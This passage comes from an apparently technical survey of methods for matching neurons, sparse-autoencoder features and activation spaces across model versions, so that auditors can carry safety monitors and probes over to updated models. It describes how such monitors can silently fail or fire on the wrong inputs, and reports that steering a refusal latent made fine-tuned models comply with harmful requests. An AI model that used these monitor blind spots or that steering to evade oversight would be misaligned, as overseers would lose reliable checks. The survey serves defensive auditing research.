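With λ = 0.3, the limit is 0.6, so the original B2, at a cost of 0.2, stays matched to its partners, while the foreign B2, at a cost of 1, is left unmatched. With λ = 0.05, even the original B2 is unmatched, and with λ = 0.6, the foreign one is matched again. The penalty λ therefore sets how different two units can be and still count as counterparts. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value, but an auditor could choose one by looking at the costs between units already known to correspond, such as those of two neighbouring checkpoints.

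Partial transport can still mislead. Once the foreign B2 is excluded, a third of A1's mass is left unmatched because A1 and B1 have unequal masses, even though B1 is a perfect match for A1. An auditor might mistake this for partial loss of the feature. Unbalanced transport, a more general version, reduces this problem by letting a unit receive more than its share as well as less, with a penalty that grows with the difference.

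A simpler way to leave units unmatched is to keep a pair only if each unit is the other's closest match. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses this rule to find units that different models have in common. The rule needs no penalty, but when one unit has split into two, it normally matches only one of the two. Two units can also be each other's closest match without being very similar.

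### From merging networks to comparing them

Researchers first used transport on network units to merge models. *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) introduced OTFusion, which works layer by layer. At each layer, it uses the previous layer's transport plan to rewrite A's incoming weights in terms of B's units. It then computes the cost between units as the distance between either their incoming weights or their activations on a few hundred inputs, and solves the transport problem with equal masses. Finally, it averages the aligned weights.

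Singh and Jaggi merged two VGG-11 image classifiers, each with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, into one with 86.0% accuracy. Averaging the two without alignment gave 17.0%. For ResNet-18, the originals had 93% accuracy and the merged network had 77.0%, compared with 18.5% without alignment. The networks had equal widths and Singh and Jaggi mostly used exact solvers, so these results support one-to-one pairing more than matching one unit to several.

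OTFusion can also merge networks of different widths, which requires matching some units to several others, but the evidence for this is modest. Merging a network with 118 million parameters into one with 3 million lowered the small network's accuracy from 89.4% to 88.4%. Further training raised the merged network's accuracy to 89.9%, slightly above the 89.6% that the small network reached with further training but no merging.

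Networks of different depths pose a separate problem, because OTFusion can only be used once we know which layers correspond. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of VGG-11 and VGG-13. The second convolutional layer has 128 channels in VGG-11 and 64 in VGG-13, so pairing layers by number would compare different stages of processing.

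Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues extended the method to transformers in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023). Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so every addition involves two transport plans, one for the stream and one for the layer's output, which may match the same coordinate differently. Averaging the two plans worked best.

Imfeld and colleagues merged two vision transformers, each with about 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging gave 7.6%, exact one-to-one alignment 24.5%, and Sinkhorn alignment 60.9%. Singh and Jaggi had found that one-to-one alignment was better for simpler networks, so matching one unit to several seems to help with something particular to transformers. Imfeld and colleagues attribute the improvement to the complexity of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. When they merged five models, Sinkhorn's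 advantage shrank to 3.3 points, at 46.6% against 43.3%. They chose ε to maximise the merged model's accuracy, but high accuracy, like a low loss barrier, is weak evidence that any particular unit has the right partner.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used transport to compare layers without merging them. Let xᵢ be the list of unit i's responses to a set of inputs in one network, and yⱼ the list for unit j in the other. With equal masses within each network, the soft matching distance is

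d(X, Y) = √( min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² is the squared distance between the two lists. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y). If a layer moves by 0.1 between the first and second checkpoints and by 0.2 between the second and third, the first and third can differ by at most 0.3. An auditor can therefore limit the total drift of a layer without comparing every pair of checkpoints. The limit applies to the layer as a whole, however, and a single monitored unit could change a great deal within it.

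The triangle inequality is one reason Khosla and Williams insist on balanced transport. Averaging each unit's correlation with its most similar partner instead makes wide layers look similar to everything. They give an example with two unrelated networks, X and Y, of three units each, and a third network, Z, that contains all six units. By the averaged score, X and Y both match Z perfectly, even though they have nothing in common. Soft matching gives X and Y each a similarity of 50% with Z.

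For comparing whole networks, 50% is the more sensible answer. But an auditor moving a monitor from X to Z wants to know whether the monitored unit has a counterpart, and it has a perfect one. Balanced transport obscures this match by forcing half of the unit's mass onto one of Y's units. A method that measures similarity between layers well can therefore still be unreliable for deciding where a label should go.

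Khosla and Williams also tested whether individual units are worth matching. They took image classifiers trained from different starting weights and gradually rotated one network's activations, which preserves the information but mixes the units. The soft matching similarity fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when they compared ResNet-20 with VGG-16, and networks trained on different datasets. The units of separately trained networks therefore match more closely than chance would predict, though far from completely.

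### Matching layers and units together

Multi-level optimal transport avoids having to decide beforehand which layers correspond. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, solve the problem at two levels:

1. For every layer in A and every layer in B, find the best transport plan between their units, using 1 minus correlation as the cost. Record its total cost.
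2. Put these totals into a new cost matrix, with a row for each layer of A and a column for each layer of B.
3. Solve a second transport problem on that matrix, giving equal mass to all layers of the same model.

If the models have different depths, one layer in the shallower model can match several in the deeper one. Shah and Khosla evaluate the matching by reconstructing each unit in A from its matched units across B's layers and correlating the reconstruction with the unit's real activations on held-out inputs.

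They compared language models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families on 2,552 prompts, keeping 20% for testing. One baseline matched each layer separately to its cheapest counterpart. Another kept the optimised unit matches but shuffled the layer matches at random. They also fitted linear maps, which predict each unit from a weighted sum of all the units in the other model's layer. The scores are average correlations:

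| Models | Multi-level transport | Shuffled layers | Cheapest layer | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.737 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.694 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 | 0.784 |

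Multi-level transport beat both transport baselines every time, but shuffling the layers lowered the score by only 0.009 to 0.048. Shuffled layers did better than the layer with the lowest transport cost in four of the six comparisons. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging over several layers, whichever they are, so the scores are weak evidence that the method has found the right layers.

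The layer plans are more convincing. Shah and Khosla measured how closely each plan follows the order of the layers, from early to late, with a score of 1 for a plan that follows it fully. A plan that spread its mass evenly would score about 0.67. On the language models, multi-level transport scored 0.83 to 0.96 and separate matching scored 0.59 to 0.93, although the method doesn't require the layers to stay in order.

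The linear maps reconstructed units much better than transport did. A linear map can combine units with positive and negative weights, while a transport plan can only average them. Adding a rotation before transport also helped, raising the score between a small and a large version of the vision model DINOv2 from 0.353 to 0.778. So two models may share a good deal of information that doesn't line up unit by unit. Shah and Khosla did not fit rotations for the language models because it would have taken too much compute.

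As a proof of concept, they added a third level that matches checkpoints. They took two training runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, with 154 checkpoints each, and obtained a plan that roughly matched early checkpoints with early ones and late with late. Matching each checkpoint separately produced no clear order. However, the method takes a lot of computation. The time to compare each pair of layers grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. Two 32-layer models require 1,024 of these layer comparisons, and two runs of 154 checkpoints require 23,716 model comparisons.

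These experiments also averaged each unit's activations over all tokens in a prompt. A monitor may depend on a unit that responds strongly to a single token, and averaging could hide a change in that response.

### Comparing SAE features by their contexts

Semantic optimal transport moves mass between the contexts in which two features are active, instead of between units. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) proposed it in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* for matching SAE features across the layers of one model. They argue that a feature's decoder direction leaves out much of its meaning, and that directions from distant layers are hard to compare.

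To compare a feature at layer A with one at layer B, the method takes these steps:

1. Find the 500 tokens in a large body of text on which each feature is most active.
2. Give each token a weight proportional to the feature's activation there, so that each feature's weights add up to 1. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by 10 therefore changes nothing.
3. Represent every token by the model's activation vector at layer A, including the tokens selected by the feature at layer B. Both features now occupy the same space.
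4. Compute the cheapest way to move one feature's weights onto the other's, where the cost is the distance between activation vectors.

The method matches each feature to the feature at layer B with the lowest transport cost. Several features can share a match because the method doesn't balance masses across features. To save time, it computes transport costs only for the 25 candidates whose average vectors are closest.

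Comparing whole distributions can distinguish features that have the same average. If one feature is equally active at positions −1 and 1 on a line, and another is active only at 0, both have an average position of 0, but the transport distance between them is 1.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, with 100 features for each pair of layers. As in the tests of SAE Match, a language model judged whether the descriptions of matched features were similar. The baselines were SAE Match, Feature Flow (which picks the decoder direction at the smallest angle) and attribution patching (which estimates how much an earlier feature contributes to a later one). These are the percentages of matches judged similar:

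| Model and layers | Semantic transport | Feature Flow | SAE Match | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

The advantage is large on Gemma and small on GPT-2. The autoencoders may explain part of the difference. GPT-2's autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, and Gemma's on what one component of each layer adds to it. Two layers can add related information in different directions, which would disadvantage methods that compare directions.

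Transport itself seems to contribute little. Cao and colleagues also tried representing each feature by the weighted average of its activation vectors, still in the shared space. The average scored 66.4% on neighbouring GPT-2 layers and 55.2% on neighbouring Gemma layers, only slightly below full transport. Between Gemma's layers 12 and 25 it scored higher than full transport, 39.6% against 33.6%, though another run of full transport with the same settings scored 37.6%. Most of the improvement over the older methods therefore comes from comparing contexts in a shared space. An auditor could start with the average, which takes much less compute.

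Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured the language model's loss, but this check was less informative. For Gemma's neighbouring layers, the loss was between 2.7477 and 2.7481 with every method, even though the share of similar matches ranged from 17% to 59%.

They also prove a condition under which limited data gives the same match as unlimited data. Let the margin Δ be the gap between the true distances of the best and second-best candidates, and let ε now stand for the largest error in any estimated distance. The match is correct whenever Δ > 2ε. Suppose the true distances are 0.30 and 0.50, so Δ = 0.20. If the errors are at most 0.08, the estimate for the best candidate is at most 0.38 and the estimate for the second-best is at least 0.42, so the match is still correct. With errors of 0.12, the estimates could be 0.42 and 0.38, which would give the wrong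 match.

An auditor doesn't know the true distances, but can repeat the matching on different samples of text and distrust any match whose margin is small compared with the variation between samples. The theorem guarantees only that the chosen feature is the nearest one. If the monitored feature has disappeared, some other feature will still be nearest, possibly by a wide margin, so the auditor also needs a maximum distance for accepting a match.

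Cao and colleagues compared only layers of the same model. The same procedure could compare two models that split text into the same tokens, using the old model's activation vectors as the shared space, but these experiments don't show how well that would work. They also excluded features that were active on fewer than 30 tokens of the sample (1.28 million tokens for Gemma). A feature for a rare kind of dangerous request might therefore be excluded unless the sample included text chosen to activate it.

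### When the models share no inputs

Ordinary transport needs a measure of how much a unit in one model differs from a unit in the other. An auditor can get this by running the same inputs through both models, even if their widths differ. But the auditor might have only stored activations from two models that served different users, and no permission to rerun the prompts. Gromov-Wasserstein transport is the alternative for such cases, because it compares distances within one model to distances within the other and needs no distances between the two models. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) and *One Size does not Fit All* (2026) describe this method.

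Let Dᵢₖ be the distance between items i and k in model A, and D′ⱼₗ the distance between items j and l in model B. The items can be units, features or the activation vectors of individual inputs. The method looks for the plan that minimises

Σ (Dᵢₖ − D′ⱼₗ)² TᵢⱼTₖₗ,

with the sum running over all i, j, k and l. If i matches j and k matches l, then i and k should be as far apart in A as j and l are in B.

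Symmetry can make this fail. Suppose both models have features for hacking, chemistry and cookery, with chemistry exactly halfway between the other two. Matching each feature to its namesake preserves all the distances, but so does swapping hacking with cookery. Both plans have a cost of zero, so a monitor for cyberattacks could be transferred to the cookery feature. If chemistry were closer to hacking than to cookery in both models, only the correct plan would have zero cost.

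*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correct match between two models' representations of inputs is unique exactly when the data have no such symmetry. The proof assumes that both models assign the same distances to the same pairs of inputs, but straight-line distances between activation vectors often differ between models. The paper also proves that symmetric data are exceptional, since an arbitrarily small change can break a symmetry. With a limited sample, however, a near-symmetry could cause almost as much trouble as an exact one, because noise may hide the small difference in cost between matches. Some training methods worsen the problem by spreading representations evenly over a sphere, where every rotation is a symmetry.

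Even when the best plan is unique, a solver may not find it. The plan appears twice in the formula, so the problem is no longer linear, and the solver can stop at a plan that is only better than similar plans. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), which matched colours between human judgements and language models, addressed this by trying many strengths of entropic regularisation and keeping the plan with the lowest distance. That makes a bad solution less likely, but it cannot choose between symmetric ones. Running a few inputs through both models would settle that choice, since a single hacking prompt is enough to tell the hacking feature from the cookery one.

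## The case for mapping whole activation spaces instead of units

Matching units makes sense only if individual units in one model correspond to units in the other. In Shah and Khosla's comparisons of language models, linear maps reconstructed activations much better than transport plans did, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. Many interpretability researchers would expect this result because they think a model represents most features as directions spread over many units. If they are right, an auditor should align the two activation spaces as wholes and map the monitored direction from one to the other, instead of matching individual units.

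### More features than units

A layer with 4,096 units has only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent more features than that. But the layer can have vastly more directions that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 (1/√4,096) of zero, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If only a few features are active at a time, these small overlaps cause little interference. Researchers call this way of packing features superposition.

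Two units can hold three features in this way, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, their readings are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only if features are rarely active together.

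Neither unit has a clear meaning here. Unit 2, for example, goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3. A second training run could store the same features with all three directions rotated by 45°. If the features take turns being active, every unit in the first model then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in the second. A single rotation lines up all three features exactly, which no pairing of units can do.

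Real networks seemed to fit this picture. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is largely why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

### The 2026 evidence that neurons are cleaner than they looked

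In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread the original cat-and-car research, which he had worked on. In language models, the dispute is about MLP neurons, the hidden units of the small layered network inside each transformer layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

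The figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still be counted. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether those responses amount to a single function. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

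If this holds generally, units are worth matching, and the main obstacle is that one model may divide a concept more finely than the other. Optimal transport suits that problem better than a rotation does. Cammarata also describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. If a neuron gained a similar new response during fine-tuning, it would still closely match its earlier version on ordinary text, but a monitor on it would have a new trigger.

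A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which supports methods like SAE Match that compare directions from different layers.

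One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Activation matching could miss a change in what the neuron adds to the output, but weight matching at least includes the outgoing weights.

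Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A readable neuron may therefore be only a small part of what an auditor needs to follow. Their *Part 2* also suggests this. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers, which can combine many units.

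Researchers disagree about how many neurons matter at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token in one model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

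None of these results comes from comparing independently trained models, so they don't show that two models learn the same neurons. Li and colleagues found few good matches between units in the deeper layers of their image classifiers, which could happen even if every unit in both networks were easy to interpret.

The results also concern MLP neurons, while many probes and sparse autoencoders read the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-style compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, both camps are partly right, because an auditor could match MLP neurons as units but would have to align residual streams as spaces.

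Auditors can't assume that a direction in activation space has the same meaning at every strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary features may not. But if a feature's meaning does depend on its strength, a map between two models could preserve the feature's direction and still change its meaning by changing its length.

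### Permutations, rotations and affine maps

The activations of model A form a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and those of model B on the same inputs form a table Y. After subtracting each column's average, every method of aligning the two spaces looks for a table of coefficients M that minimises ‖Y − XM‖², the sum of the squared differences between Y and XM. The methods differ in which tables M they allow.

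- A permutation only reorders the units, so each unit in B corresponds to exactly one in A.
- A Procrustes map is a rotation or reflection, which means that MᵀM is the identity (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). It can mix units, but all lengths and angles stay the same.
- An affine map allows any coefficients and adds a shift. It can stretch some directions, shrink others and merge several into one.

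The best Procrustes map M minimises the distance between XM and Y. As in weight matching, this is the same as maximising the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries. The sum is largest when M = UVᵀ. If the layers differ in width, researchers add columns of zeros to the narrower one. Ordinary least squares gives the best affine map.

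Moving a monitor is then straightforward. If the Procrustes map M is exact, a probe with coefficients w in A gives the same scores in B with coefficients Mᵀw, because M and Mᵀ cancel. With an affine map, it is easier to fit the map from B to A, convert each new activation vector to A's space and apply the old probe there. The same calculation can repair a probe that a model update has made inaccurate.

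Every permutation is also a Procrustes map, and every Procrustes map is also an affine map, so a freer map never fits worse on the data used to fit it. The price is that it can no longer tell some changes apart. Suppose the old model has a hacking unit h and a cookery unit c, which vary independently and by the same amount. The table covers four versions of the new model. For each, it shows which maps, fitted from the new model back to the old one, can recover h and c exactly:

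| New model's units | What happened | Permutation | Procrustes | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, h | The units swapped places | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (h + c)/√2, (h − c)/√2 | Each unit now mixes both features | No | Yes | Yes |
| h/100, c | The hacking signal almost vanished | No | No | Yes |
| 0, c | The hacking signal vanished | No | No | No |

An affine map hides the third change by multiplying the signal by 100, and pairing units by correlation would hide it too. A rescaled monitor would still work without noise, but the rest of the new model receives a hacking signal 100 times weaker and may no longer respond to it.

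Even the fourth change can look harmless if the test prompts are too narrow. If prompts about hacking nearly always contain computer code, and the new model has a separate feature for code, an affine map can approximate the hacking feature from the code feature. The fit looks good on the test prompts, but the transferred monitor raises an alarm at every ordinary programming question.

More flexible maps also need more data. Between two layers of 4,096 units, a rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters and an affine map about 16.8 million. With fewer inputs than units, an affine map can usually fit perfectly even if the models have nothing in common, so only its fit on new inputs is evidence of similarity.

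A map can fit well and transfer a probe's direction correctly without identifying a counterpart for any unit. After the 45° rotation in the earlier example, each unit in B combines both units in A in equal parts, so neither unit in A has a single counterpart in B.

### Why CKA cannot detect a swap

Researchers often want a single score for the similarity of two layers, without fitting a map. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a popular choice:

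CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the two layers arrange the inputs identically, up to a change of scale, and 0 when their activations are uncorrelated.

CKA depends only on how the activation vectors of different inputs relate to each other. Its numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between every pair of inputs' activation vectors. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, so that Y = XR, then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The two matrices are identical, so CKA is exactly 1 for any rotation.

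Swapping two units is one such rotation or reflection. In the toy network from the first section, the hacking prompt gave activations (3, 2) and the recipe gave (0, 6). After the swap, they were (2, 3) and (6, 0). Multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products gives 12 both times, and the lengths of the vectors don't change either. CKA between the original and swapped networks is therefore 1 on any set of prompts, even though the alarm on unit 1 now goes off for recipes.

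CKA can also miss the loss of a feature. Suppose a layer has 100 independent features, where 99 have equal variance and one rare feature has 1% as much as each of the others. If the new model loses the rare feature and nothing else changes, CKA falls only to about 0.9999995. Many features that matter for safety are similarly rare.

### What the different measures can distinguish

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested how well such measures recover known differences between models. They took 35 vision models, all trained on the same ImageNet data, and grouped them into families by architecture and training method. A useful measure should give higher similarity within a family than between families. They scored this with

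d′ = (average within − average between) / √(½ × (variance within + variance between)).

| Measure | What it compares | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Distances between inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between inputs | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Units, by optimal transport | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Spaces, after a rotation or reflection | 2.96 |
| Linear map | Spaces, after any linear map | 2.09 |
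| PWCCA | Shared subspaces, weighted by importance | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Shared subspaces, after removing minor directions | 1.02 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists. PWCCA and SVCCA find combinations of units in the two models that correlate as strongly as possible.

Among the measures that fit a map from one model to the other, those with more flexible maps were worse at separating model families. Wu and colleagues found the same order when they used the measures to separate regions of the visual cortex in brain scans of four people looking at photographs. This supports the worry that flexible maps remove real differences.

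But the two best measures in the table depend little or not at all on where units are, so the ranking is a poor guide for an auditor. A measure may be excellent for distinguishing models with different training and still be unable to locate a single feature. Combining the measures raised d′ to 12.42, but the combined score still describes whole models. An auditor needs a method that tracks individual features without tying them to units.

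### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, attempts this. The two are usually a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a chat model made from it. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this use of crosscoders in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined how far the results can be trusted.

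For each input, the crosscoder takes the activations of both models at one layer and computes a single list of latent strengths, the shared code. The strength of latent j is

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ · hᵇᵃˢᵉ + eⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ · hᶜʰᵃᵗ + bⱼ),

where hᵇᵃˢᵉ and hᶜʰᵃᵗ are the activation vectors, the two e's are encoder directions and bⱼ is a bias. Two decoders then reconstruct the models separately. In the base model, latent j contributes fⱼ times the direction dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ, and in the chat model fⱼ times dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ. Latent 50 is the same latent in both models from the start, so nobody has to match two dictionaries afterwards, and its direction can differ between the models.

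Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse. The original version uses an L1 penalty, μ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖), which multiplies each latent's activation fⱼ by the summed lengths of its two decoder directions. The coefficient μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Those lengths, or norms, then serve to label the latents. The relative norm difference is

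Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ − ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖, ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖)).

Δ is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length, 1 when the base direction has length zero, and 0 when the chat direction does. Minder and colleagues call a latent "shared" if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, "chat-only" if it is at least 0.9, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. A shared latent's shorter direction is therefore at least 80% as long as its longer one, and a chat-only latent's base direction is at most 20% as long as its chat direction.

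### How the L1 penalty invents differences

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a latent appear chat-only even though the base model also has the concept. Some chat-only latents may therefore represent concepts that chat training did not add.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept look absent from a model when it is only weaker there. In a simplified case, a latent is active with strength 1, the concept has true length a in a model, and training sets the decoder length s to minimise (a − s)² + μs, where μ controls the penalty on length. The best value is s = a − μ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With μ = 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the chat model gets a decoder of length 0.8. If the same concept has length 0.2 in the base model, its decoder there has length 0. The latent then has Δ = 1 and is labelled "chat-only".

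The other is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both decoder directions have length 1 and the concept has strength α, the sparsity penalty is α × (1 + 1) = 2α for a shared latent and α + α = 2α for two separate ones. Both versions also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training objective does not favour the shared one.

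To expose both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a chat-only latent and finds the multiple β of its chat direction that best explains the activations of each model:

β = Σ f (h · d) / (‖d‖² Σ f²),

where the sums run over inputs. In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, β is the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. If β for the base model divided by β for the chat model is near 0, the latent really is specific to the chat model. If the ratio is near 1, the concept is equally present in both.

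The same calculation can also show the cause. If the concept is in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it is in the part the crosscoder did reconstruct, other latents must be supplying it, which points to decoupling.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. In 109 cases, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). Some of these pairs were usually active together, as duplicates would be. But about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models may have been using one direction on different inputs. That would be the kind of change in meaning that affects most monitors.

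The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push weak directions toward zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favors a single shared latent over a split pair. Most chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for false statements by the user.

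Minder and colleagues also checked the labels against behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over the early part of a response, and the lower half closed 6%. With L1, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, so the label did not identify which latents had changed the behaviour.

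Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap early in the response but only 59% over full responses, where adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A feature missing from the dictionary may therefore have changed without any latent reflecting the change.

BatchTopK also favors latents shared by both models. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because the total reduction is 1.2. Removing this preference produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, so Minder and colleagues kept it. The preference suits their aim of avoiding false reports of change, but a false report that nothing changed is the greater concern for an auditor.

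### Small changes after narrow fine-tuning

That risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow subject. The resulting changes can be small and rare, so they add little to the reconstruction error, and the limited places in the code go to frequent features that both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) modifies the method to look for such changes.

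They reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a second loss:

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

Here a and b are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, W_base and W_ft are the two decoders, and z contains only the reserved latents. The crosscoder must therefore predict the difference between the models without the shared latents. To make the differences larger, Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran the resulting texts through both models.

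Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models, each deliberately trained to show a known behaviour. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Others had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical or financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three reserved latents with the most unequal decoder norms, inspected the texts that activated these latents most, and used the latents to steer the model.

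Delta-Crosscoder found a latent connected with the trained behaviour in all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared latents found one in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found one in four or five. In a control experiment that compared a model with an identical copy of itself, all the reserved latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the method did not produce a false difference. These results are good evidence that the method can find a narrow change, but each model had one dominant change. Real updates make many changes at once, and the experiments don't show how many the top three latents would miss.

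In the models trained on bad advice, the method also found a latent for refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering in the opposite direction made them comply with harmful ones. An auditor who knew only that a model had been fine-tuned on financial advice would have had little reason to check its refusal features.

Steering with the recovered directions often worked in the base model too. The base model normally rejected the claim about the oven, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent's direction. A latent singled out by fine-tuning may therefore already exist in the base model, and fine-tuning may only have changed when the model uses it.

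### What a "shared" label establishes

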